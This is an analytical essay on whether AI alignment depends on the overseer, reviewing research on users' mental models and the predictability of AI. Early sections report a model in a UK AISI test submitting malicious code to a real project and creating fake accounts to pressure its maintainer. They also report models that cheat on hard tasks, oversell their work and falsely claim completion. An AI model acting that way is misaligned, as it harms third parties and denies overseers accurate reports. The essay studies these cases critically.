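The best evidence that alignment is a property of the model comes from cases where the overseer's identity hardly seems to matter. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which the model being tested had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reported, Claude Mythos 5 instead targeted a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to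 pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

The overseers were professionals. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, and discovered the problem when their security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. A forecast of "no unsanctioned actions" before every run would have been right 34 times out of 43 (79%) and wrong in the nine runs where a model took them. So the overseer-relative account also counts this as a bad pairing. But if the testers had foreseen everything, they could have stopped the attack sooner, and it would have been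 just as wrong for the model to attempt it.

The model may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, then under Carlsmith's definitions, the attack might count as a mistake rather than misalignment. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

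Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the evaluation in simulation. They found that the model frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which makes the simulation excuse look weak. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

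In a review of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning had decreased over time across its production models, which Anthropic suspects is due to changes in training. If the test stays the same and the results vary between models, the models must account for the difference, so this is good evidence that some misconduct comes from the model. These comparisons did not vary the overseer, so they don't show whether the overseer also makes a difference.

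Everyday work provides milder examples. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws mostly on its author's experience with two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reports that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mainly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. On very hard tasks, the models quite commonly cheated without making this clear.

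The author could predict much of this behavior. The models tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially where nobody would immediately see whether they had done them, and to stop after filling much of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Predicting this did not lead the author to call the models aligned. They are a real example similar to the predictable saboteur, though less sinister. The author doesn't think they sabotaged anything intentionally and mainly blames training that rewarded work for looking good.

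Even so, what came to light depended partly on what the reviewer knew. When the author used other AIs to review the work, they were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and what kind to look for. And when the author asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis notes that two things can each be disposed to respond to the other, so that they produce the response jointly. The admission is a joint response because it requires both a model that tends to answer truthfully and a user who tends to ask, rather than settle for a list of checkmarks.

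The post's author also warns that this usage is unusual, with very hard tasks and long unsupervised runs, and expects fewer problems for people who work closely with a model on typical programming. That may partly explain why many AI company employees think current models are well aligned and the author doesn't. In Carlsmith's terms, both could be giving the same models different inputs and accurately reporting what they see. But the author thinks different usage explains only part of the gap between Anthropic's descriptions and the author's experience, and also suspects that Anthropic has relied too heavily on its own metrics.

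### Is every model aligned for somebody?

If alignment depends on the overseer, the word "aligned" rules out very little, because a company could defend almost any model by pointing out that a sufficiently skilled expert could oversee it safely.

The requirement about aims answers part of this objection, since an overseer's expertise can't make the saboteur aligned. There may also be models that nobody understands well enough, and AISI's testers were about as well prepared as overseers get. Even if every well-meaning model has some suitable overseer, it would still be informative to say which one, because people need to know whether a particular overseer is suitable for the model they are using.

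A company that releases a model to the public should therefore describe how aligned it is for the people who will actually use it. "Aligned for nearly all of our customers" is again a one-place description, and it is a hard one to meet. The main danger is that the company will pick the overseer who makes the model look best and blame everyone else for the trouble they have with it. Anyone who describes a model as aligned for experts should have to say which experts, and what share of the users they make up.

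### People outside the pairing

Harm to third parties is a more serious difficulty. A burglar may understand his AI thoroughly and have its eager help. The account so far requires nothing more. Carlsmith's definition has the same consequence. He imagines Bob, who wants to maximise the number of paperclips and builds an AI, Fred, that wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob, even though pursuing their goal would harm other people.

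Carlsmith deals with this by treating alignment as only one part of the challenge of "making AI go well". Defenders of the overseer-relative account could do the same and use another word for harm to outsiders. But then the attack on the software maintainer would count as misaligned only because AISI didn't want it. If AISI had wanted it, the maintainer would have been no better off, but the model might have counted as aligned.

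It seems better to treat alignment as a relation between a system, a target and an overseer. The target can include people who never use the system but whom it should at least avoid harming, such as the music school's customers. If the target includes the burglar's victims, then the burglar is a capable overseer of a system that fails its target. We can't learn whether the target includes them from how well anyone predicts the system, so the overseer-relative account has to rely on ethics or law for that.

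## What do people believe about the AI they use, and does it change how they check it?

However we define alignment, the overseer-relative account relies on the factual claims that people differ in how well they understand an AI and that understanding it helps them catch its mistakes. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied both claims, mostly through people's mental models.

### What a mental model contains

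A user might believe that a coding agent usually finishes small jobs, that it is good at page layouts and bad at time zones, and that it will probably get this particular booking form wrong. These beliefs match three components of a mental model that Katy Gero and colleagues identified in a study of people playing a word-guessing game with an AI. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) summarises the components as how the system behaves in general, what it knows about various topics, and how it acts in a single case. Gero's players tended to revise their mental models when they saw an anomaly, according to *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021). The beginner whose website looks fine sees no anomaly, so he has little reason to revise his mental model.

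Researchers also distinguish functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which include how it works inside. Most drivers have a functional model of their car, and mechanics have a structural one too. Knowing how something works doesn't guarantee that you can predict what it will do. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020) therefore examines separately whether an explanation helps people describe how a game-playing AI works and whether it helps them predict its actions.

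### Asking, predicting and watching

Researchers can find out what people believe about an AI by interviewing them, having them think aloud as they work, or asking them to draw the system. These methods capture only what people can express and are willing to share. In an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, described in more detail later, a writing assistant offered some suggestions that contained deliberate mistakes. Participants told the interviewer that they had avoided or corrected the faulty suggestions. Nobody mentioned leaving a mistake in, although the records of what they did suggest that some had.

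A prediction task can measure what people believe about an AI even if they can't explain those beliefs. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Markelle Kelly and colleagues asked participants to predict how accurately an AI would answer rounds of 12 trivia questions and rewarded them for close estimates. But people can estimate the total correctly by luck. Someone who expects an AI to get the six history questions right and the six sports questions wrong will predict the score perfectly if the reverse happens, but would have checked the six correct answers instead of the six incorrect ones.

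Researchers can also watch whether people accept or override an AI's output. These reliance choices are closest to what an overseer does, but they depend on more than people's beliefs about the AI. The engineer might check the agent's work because she distrusts the agent, or because she trusts it but would lose her job over a leak. The beginner might not check it because he trusts the agent, or because he wouldn't know what to look for.

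*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found that researchers choose methods based more on the kind of AI and the habits of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This makes the results hard to combine. If one group interviews people about a chatbot and another counts how often people override a medical AI, both may report on "mental models" without having measured the same thing.

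### Learning where an AI fails

In the founding experiment, *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used people's choices about whether to rely on an AI. They studied people who receive a recommendation from an AI and then make the final decision, as a doctor might when an AI recommends extra care for a patient. Such people most need to know when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the AI's error boundary.

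Suppose the AI gives the output h(x) for a case x. The error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the output is correct and false when it isn't. The person's mental model is a function m(x′) that is true when the person trusts the AI on that case. Here x′ is the set of features the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. When m and f differ, the person either accepts a wrong recommendation or overrides a correct one.

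Bansal and colleagues expected three things to affect how easily people learn an error boundary:

- *Parsimony* is how simple the boundary is to describe. "Wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is more parsimonious than "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and for old patients with high blood pressure".
- *Stochasticity* is how unreliable the description is. If the AI is wrong for only 90% of the young patients with low blood pressure, its boundary is more stochastic than if it were wrong for all of them.
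- *Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. It is a property of the task, but more features mean more possible boundaries for a person to consider.

They tested these in an online game. Workers on an imaginary assembly line had to decide whether objects of various shapes, sizes and colours were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if the recommendation was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so knowing about assembly lines didn't help, and workers could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

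Twenty-five hired workers played each version of the game, and on average their choices moved closer to the best possible ones as they played. One worker's Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, but then made mistakes on small blue ones. After learning about those, she made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour didn't matter. Most of her bad decisions came before round 45.

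All three properties affected how well workers did. Workers earned more when one combination of features (say, red squares) described Marvin's errors than when it took two (red squares and small circles). They generally earned less as the number of visible features rose. When Marvin made errors only on objects in the described category, but not on all of them, the share of workers choosing correctly still rose towards 100%. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects in the category and 15% of those outside it, that share stayed near 50%.

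That last result may be partly due to caution rather than ignorance. With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if 4p > 16(1 − p), where p is the chance that Marvin is right, which means p must be above 80%. Outside the category, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. A worker who understood Marvin perfectly but disliked losing money might well have pressed "compute" every time. People's choices about when to rely on an AI can therefore make their understanding of it look worse than it is.

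Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who tried but failed to learn, so the averages may overstate how well workers performed.

Even so, the experiment supports the weak version of the overseer-relative account, because two equally accurate AIs can give different results if one is easier to learn. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model with a clearer error boundary. They also warn that an update can move the boundary people have learned. But the game made learning easy. Workers found out after every choice whether it had been right and could always get the correct answer without penalty, and the music school's beginner has neither advantage.

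### When the output is language

Han and colleagues adapted the game from assembly-line objects to translations, which are less clear-cut because they can be wrong in many ways and some of the errors don't matter. Their 45 participants, whose French ranged from basic to fluent, went through 16 short French recordings with machine translations into English. Each recording came with a multiple-choice question, which a separate AI answered from the English text so that participants couldn't use their own general knowledge. For each sentence, participants could keep the machine translation or request a professional one.

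A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence the participant replaced. In a four-sentence passage, a correct answer earned 9 points after one replacement and 6 after two. A wrong answer lost the participant 6 points. The machine translation had a crucial error in 11 of the 16 passages, so a participant who replaced nothing would have got five right, or 31%. Participants averaged 68% correct.

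Their scores also tended to improve over time, except among people with basic French, who requested more and more unnecessary replacements. These participants got nearly as many correct answers as the fluent speakers (64% against 70%) but much lower scores (39 points against 57). They made up for not knowing which sentences were bad by replacing more of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Han and colleagues assigned people to language groups partly by how well they rated other translations. People who were good at spotting bad translations were therefore more likely to count as fluent.

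People learned most readily from English that sounded incomplete or unnatural, and from errors where the system had misheard the French. They found it hardest to learn from the topic, although the system did worse on sport than on science. That pattern is about as simple as an error boundary can be, but it helps only people who think to sort the passages by topic.

Some participants also got help, either a transcript of the French or highlighting on the parts of the translation that a quality-checking program considered wrong:

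| Help given | Correct answers | Average score | Score, intermediate French | Score, fluent French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 | 34.1 | 43.0 |

Highlighting gave the most correct answers but the lowest average score, because people often replaced whatever was highlighted. They intervened more but learned little about the system. The transcript seems to have helped intermediate speakers a lot, perhaps because they could see where the system had misheard. Fluent speakers' scores dropped with the transcript, and Han and colleagues suggest that it made them listen less carefully. But each of these groups had only four to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of the drop.

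### Judging an answer by how it sounds

People who use a chatbot often have only the answer itself to judge by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users don't normally see.

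Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a person who is 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-3.5, one of three models tested, the model's own confidence had a calibration error of 0.10 and discrimination of 0.75, while participants' confidence in its answers had a calibration error of 0.26 and discrimination of 0.59. Participants usually overestimated how accurate the answers were, and they were only slightly better than guessing at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

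The participants' overconfidence may be more reasonable than it looks. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those the participants saw, so a regular user who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because raising every estimate by the same amount wouldn't change how they ranked the answers.

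The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in answers that began with some version of "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations raised their confidence too. With GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra words didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Average discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies.

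People were much better at judging whether the model was right when its wording matched its real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this using only the trials in which wording and confidence happened to match. For GPT-3.5, discrimination rose to 0.69 and calibration error fell to 0.15. So how well people can anticipate a model's errors depends partly on how the model writes, even if they learn nothing new about it.

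But these better beliefs did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help because most of them didn't know the subjects well enough. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept the model's. Participants who doubted the model usually had only a guess to replace its answer, whereas a worker who doubted Marvin in Bansal's game could press a button to get the truth.

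The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Long answers and a confident tone may still sway people, which could matter more if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

### Does it help to know how the AI works?

Rismani and colleagues tested whether people oversee a system better when they know how it works. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model produced a list of suggestions, which the system then filtered. Everyone then had about 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five continuations. The researchers had set it up so that two in every five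 contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

The longer video did teach people something. For example, 79% of those who had seen it knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers expected this group to accept fewer faulty suggestions, and in a pilot with eight people the group had done so. In the main study the result went the other way:

| Average for each group | Saw how to use it | Also saw how it works |
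|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 1,000 words | 6 | 11 |
| Rating for ease of use (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 |

The final letters of people who had seen the longer video also had more errors, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted or how much they edited them. Raters judged both groups' letters about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and led people to trust it too much.

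This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). Fewer of the participants who saw the longer video were native English speakers, and the difference per 1,000 words, which was significant on its own (p = 0.015), was not significant after adjusting for native language (p = 0.073). The longer-video group had also watched five more minutes of video before they started. Both groups were checking to some extent, since someone picking suggestions at random would have accepted faulty ones about 40% of the time.

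The longer video couldn't have helped people identify which suggestions were faulty, because the researchers' software chose those at random. In Bansal's terms, the error boundary was completely stochastic, so people could find a mistake only by reading the sentence. Learning that two in five suggestions contained an error would have been more useful. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that general knowledge of how an AI works makes someone a better overseer, but no reason to doubt that knowing where the AI fails does.

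### Agents that work out of sight

In all these experiments, people judged one small output at a time. Many people now give an agent a whole job, as the beginner did with his website. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) argue in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a September 2026 proposal for a conference workshop, that such systems may make mental models harder to form and to study. Their reasons are that the systems are opaque, adapt, and increasingly act for users across files, applications and the web.

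One of their examples concerns .gitignore, a file in which programmers list the files their version-control software should leave out, often because they contain passwords. A user may believe that a coding agent can't read the listed files. If it can, she may unknowingly send her passwords to an outside company. The engineer is more likely to make this mistake than the beginner, who has probably never heard of .gitignore. Her domain expertise gives her a reasonable but false expectation of the agent, which only AI familiarity would correct.

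She might also work with the agent for months without finding out. Bansal's workers lost 16 cents when they wrongly trusted Marvin, so they found out at once, but nothing visible happens when an agent reads a file it shouldn't.

Researchers would also have trouble finding out what the engineer expected the agent to do. If an interviewer asked her how the agent works, .gitignore would come up only if one of them thought to mention it. A prediction task would have to include that file among the thousands of things the agent might read or change. If she approves the finished website with one click, that reveals very little about which of the agent's actions she expected.

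## When can people predict what an AI will do?

Before the coding agent starts on the music school's website, the engineer might try to predict several different things:

- *The exact output*, such as the code it will write for the booking form.
- *Whether the output will be correct*, for example whether each lesson will appear at the right time.
- *Whether the agent will respect a constraint*, such as leaving the file of passwords alone.

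Someone who can predict whether an AI will succeed at a task can't necessarily predict its exact output or the steps it will take. Few people can work out 4,817 × 3,926 in their heads, but nearly everyone would expect a calculator to get it right. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that an agent will build a working website without foreseeing that it will read a file it should have left alone.

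In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out a research programme called Predictable AI, which concentrates on correctness and constraints. They use the term "validity indicator" for any measurable outcome that people might want to anticipate, such as whether a result is correct or safe. They point out that people often want an AI's output to be something they couldn't have come up with themselves. A company that asks for a marketing speech may hope that the wording will surprise it, but still wants to know in advance that the speech will contain nothing offensive and sell the product.

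A simple system's mistakes can be hard to predict even when its output is easy to predict. For example, anyone can predict the output of a spam filter that lets every message through, but to predict its mistakes you would have to work out which messages are spam, which is the job the filter was supposed to do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about any classifier that always gives the same label.

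### Predictable by whom?

The same paper defines unpredictability relative to a family of predictors, meaning all the ways of forecasting that are possible with certain resources, such as data, time and computing power. In simplified form:

unpredictability = the minimum, over all p̂ in F, of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here F is the family, p̂ is one predictor's forecast, v is what happens, and S is a rule that gives worse forecasts higher scores. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

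Suppose the coding agent gets 70% of its jobs right. The beginner knows only that, so he gives every job a 70% chance of success. His average score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. The engineer can sort the jobs into two equal groups, one that the agent gets right 95% of the time and one that it gets right 45% of the time. Her average score is about 0.15. Someone who knew how every job would turn out would score 0 with the same agent.

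On this definition, predictability depends on the predictor, as the overseer-relative account requires. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also argues that aligning an AI with people's desires, interests or values requires someone to anticipate how its use will affect the user's future wellbeing. That makes the user part of what has to be predicted, though it doesn't follow that the user has to do the predicting.

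As in Bansal's game, equally reliable systems can differ in how predictable they are. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance. A passenger could learn when not to use one of them, because its failures depend only on how winding the road is, but the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system predictably works.

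Burnell and colleagues tried to predict which tasks AI agents would complete in a competition to find rewards in a simulated environment. Using the overall success rate for every agent gave a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better), and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position lowered the score to 0.154. The better agents weren't always more predictable. Sparklemotion succeeded more often than Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict.

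### What programs can predict

Much of the programme's recent work uses software to predict how AI models will behave. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that scores pairs of a language model and an "assessor", a program that forecasts which questions the model will get right. A pair's score can improve because the assessor forecasts better or because the model becomes easier to forecast.

The most detailed results come from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They used a language model to rate what each of 16,108 questions demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. They then gave the questions to 15 models and trained an assessor for each model on the ratings and on a measure of how easy each answer was to guess.

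The assessors' discrimination, or ability to tell the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, averaged 0.84. This fell to 0.81 on kinds of task left out of the training data and to 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of it. Someone who knows only a model's average mark scores 0.5, because they have to predict the same chance of success on every question.

On the same measure, the people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues scored only 0.59 for GPT-3.5, while the assessor for GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.81. This comparison is rough because the questions were different, and Zhou and colleagues included a wide range of subjects and difficulty, which probably made it easier to identify questions the model had no chance of answering correctly. But the people had the advantage of seeing the model's answers, which the assessor hadn't seen. Zhou and colleagues also report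 that six of their scales predict nearly as well as the full set, so anticipating many of these models' failures doesn't require very complicated information.

Without help, people don't seem to make good use of a question's difficulty when judging an AI's answers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* summarises 2024 work in which Lexin Zhou and others found that human ratings of a question's difficulty were a good guide to whether a language model would answer it correctly. But people used difficulty poorly when they tried to spot and reject the wrong answers.

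*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies similar ideas to jobs. It proposes comparing the demands of a job with an AI's abilities to predict where the AI will fail, just as we can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three. It argues that employers should worry more about whether they can predict an AI's failures than about how often it fails, because they can manage predictable failures. That seems right for many users but not all. The engineer in the earlier example was slightly better off with agent A, which failed less often but in a less obvious pattern. The paper adds that researchers could in principle draw up ability profiles for human-AI pairings too.

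### Available, compact and aligned

If programs can find patterns that people miss, it would help to know which patterns people can find. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, offer a theory of this. To form a mental model of a system, they argue, a person has to recognise what the system is responding to, combine this into a working picture, and apply the picture to new cases. Each step depends on one condition:

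- *Available.* The concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. People might easily suspect that a social media feed favours posts with many likes. They wouldn't think of the number of bananas the author had eaten that day.
- *Compact.* The person can treat the concept as a single unit. Likes, views and reposts fit together as "engagement". If the feed also takes account of political balance and time limits on the company's database servers, no single idea covers everything.
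- *Aligned.* The algorithm applies the concept as the person would. A feed that ranks posts by how funny they are fails this condition for anyone who doesn't share its sense of humour.

According to the theory, people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three conditions, however complicated it is inside. For example, a large language model that sorts posts into political and non-political has billions of internal settings, but most people can predict its answers because they would sort the posts in much the same way.

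"Aligned" here means that the algorithm and the person agree about how to apply a concept, not that the algorithm is trying to do what the person wants. A feed that ranks the most toxic posts first is aligned in this sense for a reader who agrees with its judgements of toxicity, even if the reader hates the feed. Similarly, the saboteur that always plants the same backdoor could meet all three conditions for the engineer. The theory is therefore about predictability and is not evidence about intent alignment.

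### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski and colleagues tested the theory with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts, having registered their hypothesis in advance. Here are some of the algorithms, with the researchers' classification of each:

| How the feed ranked posts | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
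| Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, all divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likes, but with some posts randomly moved | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant studied a feed for at least a minute without any information about the algorithm behind it. They then saw ten pairs of new posts and guessed which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, finding out each time whether they were right. After this practice, they judged 30 more pairs without feedback.

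Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 79.6% for the hardest algorithm to predict that met all three conditions, and 61.6% for the easiest that didn't. The statistical model had a term for each condition, each pair of conditions and all three together. Only the term for all three was significant, and it multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about six, beyond what the other terms would give.

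People struggled to find the rule but could apply it once they had. Those who described the algorithm correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right, while those whose description was completely wrong got 55%. When the rule was hard to find, people tended to settle for a familiar one. For example, 44% of participants whose feed didn't depend on likes, views or other engagement thought that it did. Others kept adding features to their theory after getting practice questions wrong, until it was too vague to be disproved.

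Some people made good predictions from a false theory. One participant predicted that the post with fewer words would come first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. Short posts happened to do well on that ratio. This matters for oversight because a person in her position has good reason to think she understands the system, and will keep thinking so until short posts stop doing well on the ratio.

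The result is impressive, but the test was easier than real life in one respect, because Popowski and colleagues drew one post in each pair from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. People would presumably do worse with two posts from the middle.

It is also less certain that all three conditions are necessary than that they help together. In an earlier version of the study, also preregistered, the combination of availability and alignment had a significant effect even without compactness. The researchers traced this to an algorithm that divided likes by views. Many people had predicted it well using theories unrelated to that ratio, and people did worse in a follow-up study with posts that no longer allowed this. The researchers then replaced three algorithms, added many more and ran the main experiment again. This was reasonable, and they report it openly,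 but it means that they chose the algorithms behind the final result partly in response to the earlier one.

### The conditions depend on the person

Popowski and colleagues say that no algorithm meets all three conditions of being available, compact and aligned for everyone. Whether each condition holds depends on the person, and they think the differences are mostly between experts and non-experts. They mention a classic experiment in which expert chess players could reconstruct a board after a brief look because they saw groups of pieces where novices saw separate ones. Similarly, a doctor may recognize a single disorder in symptoms that seem unrelated to the patient.

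This comes close to supporting the overseer-relative account. Suppose the coding agent follows the principle of least privilege, a security rule that gives each user only the access they need. The engineer knows the rule and can use it to predict dozens of the agent's settings, while the beginner sees dozens of separate choices. Her domain expertise makes the rule available and compact for her but not for him. As with .gitignore, it can also mislead her, because the third condition fails if she and the agent disagree about what access a teacher needs.

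However, the experiment tested ordinary users, and the researchers classified each algorithm by what most Americans with some experience of social media would find available, compact and aligned. Because the experiment didn't compare experts with non-experts, the 85% and 54% figures are not evidence for the researchers' remark about expertise, although the remark follows from the theory and fits older research on chess.

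### From feeds to agents

A feed-ranking algorithm repeats one task, and participants only had to choose between two posts. An agent building a website takes many different steps, each with many possibilities. Even if the engineer could predict each step with 85% accuracy, her chance of getting all of 20 independent steps right would be about 4% (0.85^20). The algorithms in the experiment also did not change or adapt to the user, and Popowski and colleagues say they have not yet tested the theory on personalised algorithms or outside social media.

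An overseer rarely needs to predict every step, though. She needs to know where the agent will go wrong, and Popowski and colleagues say their theory would need extending to cover that, since predicting errors often requires some understanding of a system's internals. There is a simple reason to expect trouble. An expert can often predict a capable AI's answer by working out the right answer herself, but anyone who relies on this method will always predict that the AI is right. It therefore gives no warning of mistakes. (It also stops working once the AI can solve problems that the expert can't.)

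The theory may carry over better to constraints. "Never email the customers" is an available and compact idea for both the beginner and the engineer, whatever the agent does along the way. Whether the idea is aligned depends on how the agent interprets it. The agent might not count an automatic booking confirmation as emailing a customer, even if the beginner does. As with the forecast of "no unsanctioned actions" in AISI's exercise, the beginner could predict compliance every time and usually be right without ever foreseeing a violation.

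### Do an AI's explanations help?

Unlike the feeds, a language model can explain its answers. Researchers test whether these explanations help people predict the model's behavior by measuring counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model would answer a changed version of the question. The explanation helps if people predict better when they have also read it.

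In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test on GPT-4 with 28 volunteers and yes-or-no questions. One kind of change turned "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Another altered an assumption, such as by replacing the king of France with a president in a question about whether he visited Berlin. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers first without its explanations, then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

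The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat all the predictions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −3 to +7 percentage points. This interval is only a rough guide, because each volunteer made many predictions. The explanations may therefore have helped somewhat, done nothing or done slight harm, and Hong and Roth warn that the study has little power to detect small effects. The rise in confidence is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, but the explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of it.

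Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. On the "some birds" type, people were right 82% of the time without the explanation, so they had little room to improve. When the change altered an assumption, they were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. Both figures are below the 50% expected from coin-flipping, so something was leading people to the wrong answer.

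The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps people predict a model's answer when it contains a criterion that the model also applies to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to correctly predict the model's answer about whether American pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

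Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and the models gained far more from the explanations. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. But the models could decline to guess, and part of their gain may come from declining less often. The models agreed with the human volunteers only about 60% of the time, so their results are weak evidence of what people would learn.

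A larger experiment found a similar gap between feeling able to predict a system and being able to. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested 200 people on a much simpler program that labels a sentence positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It handles contractions badly, so it labels "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 labelled sentences, half of them labelled wrongly, and then predicted the program's labels for new ones. Some also saw how much each word had counted, shown as coloured highlighting or a bar chart.

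These explanations did not make a significant difference to how well people predicted the labels. The explanations were accurate, because the program just adds up word scores, so inaccuracy can't explain this result. However, there were only 25 people for each type of explanation, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The highlighting and the bar charts contained the same information, but people who saw the highlighting rated the program as more predictable. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got worse but their ratings didn't fall.

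Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. The correlation between how predictable people found the program and how well they predicted it was only 0.05. However, a more flexible analysis found that people who felt more able to predict the program were somewhat more accurate, while those who trusted it more were less accurate. Someone who wants to know whether she can predict her coding agent would therefore do better to write down predictions and check them than to ask herself how well she understands it.

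## Can a more capable model be worse for the people who rely on it?

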